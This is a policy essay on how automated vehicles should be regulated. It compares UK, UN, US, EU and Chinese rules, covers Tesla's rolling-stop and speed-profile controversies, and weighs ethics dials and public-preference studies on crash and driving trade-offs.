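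The Department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will, taken together, be as safe as careful drivers. A driving test works for people partly because a learner who handles ten junctions well probably understands junctions. Software can handle the same ten and fail at the eleventh for a reason that would not affect a human driver. Waymo's vehicles drove well in most respects even though they passed stopped school buses. Behavioural tests are a reasonable basis for allowing the first vehicles on the road, but they do not replace counting outcomes afterwards.

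The draft also leaves out explainability. Respondents had listed transparent, risk-based decisions among the behaviours they wanted specifically from automated vehicles. The Department replied that explainability, like resistance to hacking, is best dealt with elsewhere in the regulations, but it names a document only for hacking. The omission matters more because the principles are unranked. If a developer has to decide when reducing harm outweighs compliance, somebody in government should be able to find out what it decided. The safety case that the UN rules require may reveal some of these decisions.

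### Responses and timetable

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Industry groups mostly approved. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft as a foundation for regulation. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, by the technology trade association techUK, backs the careful and competent driver standard, the use of behaviours and the narrow scope. It also asks for further guidance, alignment with international rules, and flexibility in judging classes of behaviour "proportionately and in context".

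Flexibility would help a vehicle that has a good reason to cross a solid line, but it would also help a developer whose vehicles cross too often, so the guidance matters more than the request for flexibility. techUK would like the government to publish a map of where the wider regulations address each public concern that the principles omit. That would be an easy way to find out where, if anywhere, they cover explainability.

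The law firm Stewarts wants firmer duties. Its lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne argue that principle 6 should require vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, not just "seek to" do so, though they accept that this may be too ambitious for the first vehicles. They also consider principle 7's phrase "being considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists too weak, and want the principles to cover scooters and similar small vehicles. They want principle 10, which concerns the territory where a vehicle operates, to require that vehicles can adapt to other countries' laws, because owners will take them abroad.

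Stronger verbs in these standards would make it easier to criticise a developer after a crash, but would still not specify how a planner should divide the road between a cyclist and a lorry.

The Department is analysing the responses. The minister, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would receive the final statement for approval in 2027. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027. The ten principles remain proposals until Parliament approves a statement.

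### The UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two instruments because countries approve vehicles differently. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The Global Technical Regulation also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

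The UN Regulation isn't yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 as Regulation No. 185 (a provisional number). It applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The UN rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews it. The rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

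Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes some duties from the draft Global Technical Regulation. The system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. The draft also requires a safety management system with audits, a description of the conditions the vehicle can handle, monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is in use, and a safety data recorder. It sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no particular technology.

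The duty not to cause a collision can't be a hard constraint in practice, although it reads like one, because no vehicle has zero risk and the safety case only has to show that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable". The wording also allows a planner that prioritizes avoiding fault over reducing severity. A developer could defend either planner in nuTonomy's experiment, because the one that stayed in its lane didn't cause the collision and the one that swerved reduced the severity.

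National authorities can narrow such phrases through guidance. The draft UN Regulation includes a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic. A British proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that a vehicle doesn't violate this requirement through normal interactions, such as other drivers slowing down while it joins a motorway or waits to turn. Clarifying one phrase at a time is slow, but it answers the worry that a vehicle might have to wait forever at a busy junction.

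The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They use tests and performance requirements, supplemented by manufacturers' documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. They go further than the duties Sidley quotes in specifying whose safety counts. They repeat the German ban on weighing personal characteristics, and they forbid manufacturers to put the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of people outside it. That would exclude a purely egoistic planner, such as the one in the study by Tolksdorf and colleagues. It still allows any weighting that gives people outside the vehicle at least as much weight as those inside, and so allows at least two of the four gaps for the cyclist.

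In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework. This description is fair because the rules' main terms still need interpreting.

### The United States

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated the design of vehicles, while the states have regulated driving. An automated driving system is part of a vehicle's design and also does the driving, so it falls under both federal and state regulation.

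Federal vehicle standards are closer to Kaplow's rules than the UN text is, because federal law requires them to be specific and objective. Manufacturers certify that they comply. The standards don't explicitly address fully driverless systems, and the states are the main regulators of such vehicles on public roads, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). For example, no federal standard specifies how a vehicle should behave around a stopped school bus. NHTSA dealt with the Waymo incidents through its general power to investigate safety defects. That power works like a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the regulator decides after the event whether the risk was unreasonable. Before then, the developer makes all the choices, subject to state law.

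The UN rules may not change this. The United States takes part in the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the draft conflicted with federal standards. A country that decides it can't adopt such a regulation only has to explain why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules.

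Under the regulations for driverless vehicles that California adopted in 2018, a manufacturer had to certify that its vehicle was designed to obey the state's traffic code and local rules, except where a breach was necessary to make its occupants or other road users safer. At the blind bend, a Californian vehicle could therefore cross the line if waiting was more dangerous. The regulations put safety above compliance, a question the British draft leaves open, but they let the manufacturer judge when a breach was "necessary". In Germany, by contrast, the vehicle stops and a person decides.

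The Californian wording suits emergencies better because it doesn't rely on somebody answering in time. It is also easier to abuse, because a developer could call a breach necessary even when slowing down earlier would have avoided it. Only a review of the vehicle's records would reveal this.

### China

China has put more effort into testing whether vehicles follow traffic rules. A method it presented to the UN working group covers 12 core driving tasks and has 398 evaluation criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*. Authorities check these criteria in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. The tests are based on the principle that automated vehicles should follow the same traffic rules as human drivers in the country where they operate.

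Of these approaches, this one is the closest to a set of rules in Kaplow's sense, with nearly 400 criteria. The developer still decides how the vehicle behaves in situations the criteria don't describe and how it chooses among lawful actions.

Someone also has to translate the law into conditions that software can test, and the translation can change the law's meaning. *ROMAN* (2026), a paper on testing automated vehicles, gives a formula for turning right at a red light. If the vehicle intends to turn right, is at the junction and has no vehicle or pedestrian with priority ahead of it, the formula requires its speed to exceed a set value within a certain time. Chinese law lets drivers turn in these circumstances but doesn't oblige them to. The formula makes the turn mandatory, so a vehicle that waited for the green light would fail the test without breaking the law.

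*ROMAN* also treats official penalties as a baseline for how serious a violation is. In China, a driver who runs a red light receives six demerit points. Demerit points all use the same unit, which is an advantage over the fines and prison terms that Knox and colleagues considered. But legislators set penalties partly to deter people, which is unnecessary for software, so a developer who used the points as weights in a cost function would be using values meant for a different purpose.

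In July 2025 China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for research and development in driving automation. Under the guidelines, developers should put human life and safety first. Because this is guidance, it leaves developers even more discretion than the German statute, which makes a similar priority a condition of vehicle approval.

### Do legislators know enough?

Legislators may not know enough to specify good outcomes for a driving system. In Kaplow's terms, that is an argument for standards, because the people who apply the law later will know more than those who wrote it.

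A serious objection to having legislators set the standards is that some of the choices are invisible to anyone who hasn't built a system. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) describes one such choice in perception. Suppose the software gives a patch of the camera image a 60 per cent chance of being street and a 40 per cent chance of being a dog. Standard software picks the likelier answer, street. But if missing a dog is twice as bad as seeing one that isn't there, calling the patch street has an expected harm of 0.8 (40 per cent of 2) and calling it a dog has an expected harm of 0.6 (60 per cent of 1), so the software should treat it as a dog.

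Camera software that always picks the likelier answer treats missing a pedestrian and detecting one who isn't there as equally bad mistakes. Almost nobody believes they are. Yet Chan and colleagues point out that none of the German, European or international ethics commissions on automated driving explicitly mentioned the issue. The researchers studied only one kind of camera software, and real vehicles combine several sensors, which may catch such errors.

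A legislator who knew about the problem could still make it worse. If the law required software to weigh a missed pedestrian 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the software would treat an object as a pedestrian whenever the chance that it was one exceeded about 1 per cent. The car would brake for shadows, and drivers behind would run into it. To set the weight well, legislators would need to know how often the software is unsure.

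Technical rules also become outdated quickly. The UN text took between five and ten years to write, with NHTSA and Sidley giving different figures. By comparison, Waymo updated more than 3,000 vehicles in 12 days.

All of this is a reason not to write detailed software settings into statutes. It is a much weaker reason to keep public authorities from deciding what risk is acceptable, because technical knowledge doesn't settle that question. A developer can estimate better than a legislator how many cyclists will be hurt at each passing distance, but it has no special knowledge of whether two fewer injured cyclists are worth three more injured passengers. Germany settled part of this trade-off for country roads by setting a minimum passing distance that any driver can understand.

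Regulators can also set a required result and let developers choose the software settings. They could limit how often a vehicle may fail to detect a pedestrian at a given distance, and also limit needless braking, rather than set the penalty the software assigns to missing a pedestrian. Developers would then look for settings that meet both limits. If none did, the regulator would learn that its limits were too strict, and tests on a track could show this without any deaths.

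The argument for standards also assumes that a better-informed court or regulator will eventually work out what they require. But courts see only the crashes, so they have the same difficulty as a regulator who judges events afterwards in Wongpiromsarn's pedestrian example. The authority that approves the vehicle is better placed to ask about the policy the vehicle follows each time it passes someone. It could require developers to declare the few figures that matter most to other people, such as passing distances, following distances and the accepted chance of hitting somebody. The monitoring duties in the UN rules would let it compare the declared figures with what the fleet does, and the figures that worked could later become rules for everyone.

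## Choices made by developers, operators and owners

When the law sets only a general standard, private parties decide how much room a vehicle leaves a cyclist, how assertively it takes its turn at a four-way stop and whether it keeps driving in heavy rain.

| Party | What it can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, risk thresholds, training data, and which settings anyone else can change | Waymo sets the rewards that its driving model trains on |
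| Operator | Streets, hours and weather, the number of remote staff, and when they may step in | Engineers on a university campus barred Autoware from the opposite lane |
| Owner | Any setting the developer leaves open | Tesla drivers choose one of five speed profiles |

The developer makes the largest share of the choices because it decides what operators and owners can change. Its training data can also make a vehicle more or less assertive without anyone setting a numerical value for assertiveness.

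An operator's staffing can affect safety too. Suppose each taxi asks remote staff for help once every two hours on average, each request takes an average of one minute to handle, and both times vary at random. One agent looking after 60 taxis is busy half the time, and a taxi waits about a minute on average before the agent responds. With 108 taxis, the average wait is about nine minutes, which is far too long for a taxi stopped just past a blind bend.

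The roles can overlap or divide in unexpected ways. Waymo both develops its system and runs the service. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that when Waymo was a Google project, Google programmed the cars to be able to exceed the posted speed limit but left that decision to the operator in charge of the car.

### How much to leave to the developer

Developers know their own systems best. A company can simulate a new passing distance over millions of recorded encounters before any customer rides with it, and may notice side effects that a regulator would miss, such as cars behind braking hard more often. It can also correct a mistake within days, as Waymo tried to do after the school bus incidents. If companies are free to choose their methods, they can compete on safety and adopt a better method without waiting for a new regulation.

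Competition works best on problems that customers notice, such as hard braking and late arrivals. It may work against cyclists, who aren't the developer's customers and can't object to the weight the company gives their interests if it keeps that weight secret.

Developers can correct a vehicle's behavior overnight, which is a real advantage, but they can also spread a mistake just as fast. Their discretion is therefore easiest to defend when the consequences fall on the company's own customers, as with a slower route or a gentler ride, and hardest to defend when they fall on people outside the vehicle.

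### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla sent an update to a limited group of customers who were trying out its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. FSD is a driver-assistance product, so the human driver has to supervise it throughout. The update included a "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without halting. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

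- the feature was on in the driver's profile settings;
- the junction was an all-way stop;
- the car was already travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

NHTSA discussed the feature with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, 15 months after the release, Tesla decided to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla removed the feature with another over-the-air update. The company knew of no related crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

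Musk had a point about the speed. At 5.6 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 2 metres. But two of the conditions required only that the car had not *detected* anybody, and a full stop gives the cameras more time to detect a pedestrian they have missed. The lack of known crashes is also weak evidence of safety, because the feature ran on a fairly small fleet supervised by human drivers. Rolling through saved a few seconds and reduced nobody's risk, so it was a convenience in the sense used earlier, not a justified violation.

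Drivers and Tesla shared responsibility for the choice. The setting was in the driver's profile, but Tesla had decided to offer it and had set the conditions under which the car would break the law. The people crossing at those junctions had no part in either decision. A year later, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 vehicles, partly because FSD didn't always obey speed limits or stop completely, according to Fortune (2023).

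### Speed profiles and the 50 per cent margin

Tesla had meanwhile given drivers a broader choice of driving style. Not a Tesla App reported that version 10.3 of the test software introduced profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, which changed the car's following distance and acceleration. In October 2025 Tesla added Sloth and Mad Max, two profiles more extreme than the earlier ones. It had tested a Mad Max mode in 2018 and withdrawn it after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*.

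Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, now describes five driving profiles. Sloth drives at or below the speed limit, Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard adjusts to the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still and changes lanes even more often. Only the description of Sloth mentions the speed limit. The car's speed also depends on the posted limit, the speed of nearby vehicles and past data from other Teslas, so a driver who picks Hurry doesn't know exactly what speed she has chosen.

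An earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* let drivers set a percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the profiles replace that exact setting, and a more assertive profile has a higher top speed. Tesla now sets the numbers and drivers choose only how assertive the car is, though they remain responsible for its speed. Tesla also changed the default profile from Standard to Sloth, which may matter more than the Mad Max profile if most new owners keep the default.

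NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driver assistance mode within weeks. It had just opened an investigation into 2.9 million vehicles with Full Self-Driving (FSD), based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that the regulator also said the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Regulators can't assign responsibility this way for an automated vehicle, which has nobody at the wheel.

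European drivers kept a percentage setting for how far Tesla's FSD could exceed the speed limit. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved FSD in April 2026 with a margin of up to 50 per cent over the limit the car had recognised, so a car could do 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, asked the EU to reject this function. Its legal argument is based on UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* explains that the regulation doesn't allow a driver to set a default margin above the limit.

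The council also objected to a function that adjusts the maximum speed to the car's surroundings. It accepts the use of road layout and markings for this, but not the speed of other cars, because speeding drivers are a poor guide to the limit. The problem would grow as more cars used the function, because cars that mostly set their speed by one another can settle at a speed that nobody chose.

In November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the speed margin from 50 to 10 per cent, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). In a 30 km/h zone, a car at 45 km/h has 125 per cent more energy in a crash than one at the limit, and a car at 33 km/h has 21 per cent more. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* reports that the margin also resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car, and that other speed functions are off by default.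 The reset may be meant to answer the objection to a default margin, though a driver can still choose to speed on every trip. EU member states could vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

A limit on the driver's setting can't correct the car's own mistakes. The Belgian group Johanna.be tested FSD over about 400 km in July 2026 and found that it broke the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches, averaging 44 km/h. The screen often showed a limit of 50 even when the car had recognised the 30 sign, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). The testers used neither of the disputed speed functions. Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, but it also reported that the car was cautious and courteous around them.

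### A dial between self-protection and altruism

A speed profile lets the owner trade safety for time. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control with three settings that would let her choose how the car weighs her own safety against other people's when an accident is unavoidable. On the altruistic setting, the car would sacrifice the passenger to save others. On the egoistic setting, it would sacrifice others to save the passenger, and on the impartial setting, it would minimise deaths. If the passenger isn't in danger, the car would minimise deaths on any setting.

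Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A human driver who kills someone to save her own life, in danger she didn't create, can often plead necessity.
2. A programmer is in no danger and decides beforehand, so the same defence may not protect him.
3. Producers who choose the setting will come under pressure to favour passengers, and if the state imposes an impartial one, many people may refuse to use the cars and lose their other safety benefits.
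4. The passenger should therefore choose, and take responsibility for the choice.

The second step creates a problem for the fourth, because the passenger also decides beforehand. Contissa and colleagues reply that necessity may still excuse her, since her own life is at stake. But they accept that deciding in advance removes another of the driver's excuses, that she only let the car continue on its course. They don't explain why deciding in advance should remove one excuse but not the other. The third step has a similar weakness, because customers who want their cars to favour them can set a dial to do so.

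They also describe a continuous dial, for cases where deaths are only probable. The passenger's life has a weight of x, and a third party's has a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each probability of death by the weight and takes the option with the lower result. Suppose swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger and going straight on has a 70 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian:

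| Weight on passenger (x) | Swerve | Straight on | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight on |

With the dial at 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10 per cent chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful. They leave each legal system to set a "threshold for acceptable selfishness", and would hold both the manufacturer and the passenger liable if the dial went past it.

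### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that nobody should have such a dial. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes and summarises their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever other owners choose, each owner is safer if her own car protects her.
2. Self-interested owners will therefore choose self-protection, and well-meaning owners will follow once they see that others are taking advantage of them.
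3. When everyone has done so, more people die than if every car were impartial, and each owner is in more danger.
4. No owner can put this right alone, so the government should prescribe one setting for all cars, which minimises harm to everyone affected.

The choice between selfish and impartial settings is a prisoner's dilemma, because each person does better by choosing the selfish setting but all are worse off when everybody does. In the slides *Autonomous cars*, Pan (2022) gives an example with three people in two cars, where an impartial setting leads to 1 expected death and selfish settings lead to 1.5. Those figures follow if one car carries two people and the other carries one, only one car can be saved, and chance decides which car's software is in control. Impartial software always saves the car with two people, so one person dies. Selfish software saves its own car, so one person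 dies half the time and two people die the other half.

The same assumptions can fill in the whole payoff table. If an owner is equally likely to be in any of the three seats, and her setting applies in whichever car she is in, her chance of dying is:

| | Others choose impartial | Others choose self-protection |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses impartial | 33% | 67% |
| She chooses self-protection | 17% | 50% |

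Self-protection cuts her risk by 17 percentage points in either column. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk rises from 33 to 50 per cent.

### Testing the payoffs

The result in the table depends on one car carrying more people than the other. If each carried one person, somebody would die under any setting, and having every car protect its own occupants would leave the average risk unchanged. Self-protection causes a collective loss only where an impartial car would save more people or expose someone to a lower risk of death.

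The stakes for each owner are also very small. Suppose an owner has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being in such a case, which is another invented figure. At the US value of $11.6 million for preventing a death, self-protection is worth about $19 a year to her, but it increases the expected harm to others by about $39. Contissa and colleagues suggest that insurers would charge more for selfish settings. A surcharge that reflected the harm to others would make the impartial setting the cheaper choice for her, and the government could then let owners choose their own settings. This works only if insurers know the setting and pay for the harm it causes.

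A more serious problem is that the table treats everyone on the road as an owner who might be in either car, but cyclists and pedestrians have no setting to choose. In the earlier example, reducing every car's gap from the cyclist from 1.75 to 1.5 metres cuts the passenger's risk from 2 to 1 in a billion passes and raises the cyclist's from 7 to 12. Someone who is the passenger in nine such encounters out of ten, and the cyclist in the tenth, has an average risk of 2.5 in a billion at the wider gap and 2.1 at the narrower one, so she is better off when every car protects its passengers. Only people who are the cyclist in more than one encounter in six are worse off.

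For most car users, then, the cyclist case isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because they gain when every car puts its own occupants first, and cyclists bear the added risk. This undermines the claim that a mandatory setting is in everybody's interest, and some owners would be right to think they lose under a mandate. A mandate can still be justified, but only as fairness to people outside the car.

The assumption that owners will choose selfishly is plausible. Contissa and colleagues cite surveys in which people wanted others to have impartial cars but preferred cars that would protect them for themselves. Still, many owners could keep an impartial setting if it were the default, especially when the personal gain from changing it is worth only a few dollars.

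Bracanović rejects both proposals. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and that a mandatory one takes a moral decision away from individuals and lets the state sacrifice some of them for others. He would forbid any programming that chooses one human life over another. That ban may be workable in a rare crash, where the car could simply brake in its lane, but it doesn't resolve the cyclist case, where every gap endangers somebody.

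### Capping the dial

One compromise would be to let owners choose how much their car favours its occupants, up to a legal limit. Self-interested owners would still choose the maximum, so the limit would become the usual setting. Whoever set it would be doing much of what Gogoll and Müller want the government to do, which is to choose one ethics setting for all cars. The harm from owners' self-interest would depend on how strict the limit was.

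If x is capped at 0.6, an owner can count her own life as at most one and a half times anyone else's. In the three-person example, a car with one occupant then saves the two people in the other car, because two lives outweigh one and a half. Everyone's risk falls back to 33 per cent, the same as under the mandate. Any cap below two-thirds has that effect. The car also leaves the cyclist 1.75 metres, as an impartial car does, and would reduce the gap to 1.5 metres only if x exceeded 0.83.

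A cap of 0.6 answers most of the prisoner's dilemma objection, but it doesn't prevent every bad result. The car would still kill a pedestrian for certain if the alternative was more than a 67 per cent chance of killing its passenger. The cap also makes the dial nearly pointless. In the cyclist example, every setting from just above 0.4 to 0.6 produces the same gap. A range wide enough to change how the car usually drives would also allow settings that put other people in more danger.

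The European Union's ban on putting passengers' lives above those of people outside the vehicle effectively caps the dial at 0.5, where both count equally. An owner could still be allowed to choose a setting in the altruistic half, which favours people outside. Few cyclists would object to such a setting, but it would also apply to the owner's passengers, including a child who never agreed to it.

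## What the public prefers and whether it should decide

Developers can use surveys and workshops about automated vehicles to predict which vehicles people will buy or ride in. Officials can treat the results as advice and then decide for themselves. The results can also be binding, so that developers must build in whatever the public chose. A binding standard needs much better evidence than a sales forecast, because a poor standard changes the risks for everyone on the road, while a poor forecast costs a company money.

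### Approving of a car and buying one

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. In most scenarios, a car could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger.

| Survey | Participants | Main result |
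|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of the sacrifice if it saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | With a relative in the car, the median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths |
| 4 | 267 | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points out of 100 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
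| 5 | 376 | Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it |

Participants wanted other people to have cars that minimise deaths, but preferred to buy one that would put their own safety first. This supports Gogoll and Müller's assumption that owners will protect themselves if they are free to choose. But participants also disliked the mandatory setting that Gogoll and Müller propose as the remedy.

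Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring automated cars to minimise total harm could lead to more deaths than it prevents if it puts buyers off. Suppose, to use invented figures, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, that self-protective automated cars would kill 500, and that harm-minimising ones would kill 495. The requirement would save five lives a year, but if it delayed the switch to automated cars by four days, more people would die in the first year than without it.

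That warning depends on people acting as they said they would in the survey. In 2015, respondents were answering questions about a product nobody could buy, and the scenarios described certain death rather than a tiny risk of it. Many people ride in driverless taxis even though they don't choose a crash setting. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that the gap in their last survey reflects opinion at the very beginning of a public debate and may not persist.

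*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly 40 million decisions from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors from 233 countries and territories whom a car should spare. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

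The forty million decisions did not come from a representative sample, because visitors chose to take part and many were young, educated men. The website also made them choose one side or the other. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option of treating both sides equally, and most participants wanted cars to ignore age, gender and status. The preference for saving the young, which German law forbids vehicles to act on, may therefore owe much to the forced choice.

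Some moral judgements seem to be widely shared. In a 2020 follow-up, Awad and colleagues put three classic trolley cases to 70,000 people in 42 countries, and found that people in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability. But they didn't retest the preference for sparing the young.

### Comparing ordinary manoeuvres

A planner has to choose how much room to leave beside a parked van, and questions about who should die don't help with that choice. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) covers everyday driving instead. The researchers, most of them at the driverless-car company Motional, made videos of a car driving through 92 simulated scenes in several different ways. Sixty-five people watched pairs of videos of the same scene and picked the more reasonable driving. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, an average of 24 per pair.

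| Share choosing the more popular video | Number of pairs | Proportion of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 45% |

People agreed more often than the crash debate might suggest, but in about one in five comparisons, at least 30 per cent disagreed with the majority. These proportions don't show how often people would disagree about real traffic, because Helou and colleagues deliberately included difficult comparisons. The study also left out bicycles, traffic lights and bad weather.

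When nearly everyone agrees, their answers can correct the experts. Motional's specialists wrote a rulebook without seeing the answers. In one scene, the rulebook favoured a car that changed lane to leave more room for pedestrians on the pavement, but none of the 14 people who compared the two videos preferred it. In another, all 14 preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook ranked the second car higher because it gave staying on the correct side strict priority over that clearance. Ignoring very small violations, as Wongpiromsarn's later rulebooks do by setting a threshold, could fix this.

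### What people say after discussion

The British government used a slower method for its research on the careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and the countryside around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. They questioned an expert, discussed road casualties and worked through driving scenarios. Nick Reed, who co-wrote the report, had earlier led the proposal for an ethical goal function.

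Participants described good driving mainly through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space and showing consideration. Few had a clear idea how often people crash, but participants thought casualty figures mattered once they saw them. They disagreed about how strictly a vehicle should follow rules. Rural drivers expected it to cross road markings when necessary to manoeuvre safely. Rural non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code very closely, but they too would let it break the law to avoid an accident. This exception resembles the justified violation discussed earlier.

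The share of those surveyed who considered the careful and competent driver a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38 per cent before the workshops to 73 per cent afterwards. A chart presented this driver as a "golden standard", well above the average, and the Department for Transport report accepts that the comparison may have increased support.

The government proposes a more modest standard in *Automated vehicles*, that of a sober, attentive driver of ordinary skill. Someone who accepted a "golden standard" in a workshop hasn't necessarily accepted this one.

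Officials treated the workshops as advice. They adopted the focus on behaviour but not the numerical target that one participant suggested. The workshop report also recommended robust measures of outcomes, but the draft adds no measures to the two aims already in the Act. Officials are entitled to reject such advice, and publishing the research lets outsiders see what they rejected.

For *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, Saarinen (2024) interviewed five people about crash dilemmas and also held a group discussion in which participants had to justify their choices and look for a consensus. They preferred a vehicle that follows predictable rules to one that optimises outcomes, because rules would let other road users know in advance how the vehicle would decide. They wanted harm to fall on whoever was responsible for the danger, and on the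 vehicle's user by default. They strongly opposed choosing between people by age or similar characteristics.

Five interviews and one discussion can't support Saarinen's suggestion that research should move away from minimising harm and towards predictability. Even if the five interviewees had been a random sample and had all agreed, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that more than about 55 per cent of the population shared their view. The interviews also covered only life-threatening dilemmas, not ordinary driving.

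The thesis is more useful as a source of ideas to test. Saarinen suspects that people favour some lives over others mainly when nobody asks them to defend the choice, which would fit Bigman and Gray's result. Larger studies could test this by asking only some participants to give reasons. They would also need to separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of group pressure, because a quiet participant may give way to a confident one without being persuaded.

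### Survey answers inside the software

Developers can also build public preferences directly into a vehicle's software. Chan and colleagues tested this with the penalties that camera software assigns to its mistakes, such as mistaking a dog for part of the street. In an online survey, they showed 520 people pictures of streets with one object marked. For each possible mistake about that object, participants chose a penalty from 1 to 1,000,000, where 1 meant no worse than mistaking a car for a bus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to answer either as a passenger in the car or as somebody outside it.

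The researchers then put each group's average costs into the same camera software and counted the people it missed in a standard set of street images. They counted a person as missed if the software recognised half of their outline or less.

| Who set the costs | Average cost of mistaking a person for road | People missed within braking distance at 30 km/h | People missed within braking distance at 50 km/h |
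|---|---|---|---|
| Participants answering as passengers | 55,000 | 77 | 534 |
| Participants answering as outsiders | 324,000 | 82 | 607 |
| Men | 40,000 | 79 | 550 |
| Women | 447,000 | 81 | 599 |
| Nobody (standard software) | Same as any other mistake | 90 | 745 |

With any group's weights for the different mistakes, the software missed fewer people than under the standard setting, but it mistook more of the background for people. With the passengers' weights, 85 per cent of the area it labelled as human was human, compared with 88 per cent under the standard setting. Most of the benefit probably came from treating a missed person as worse than other mistakes, a judgement hardly anyone would dispute.

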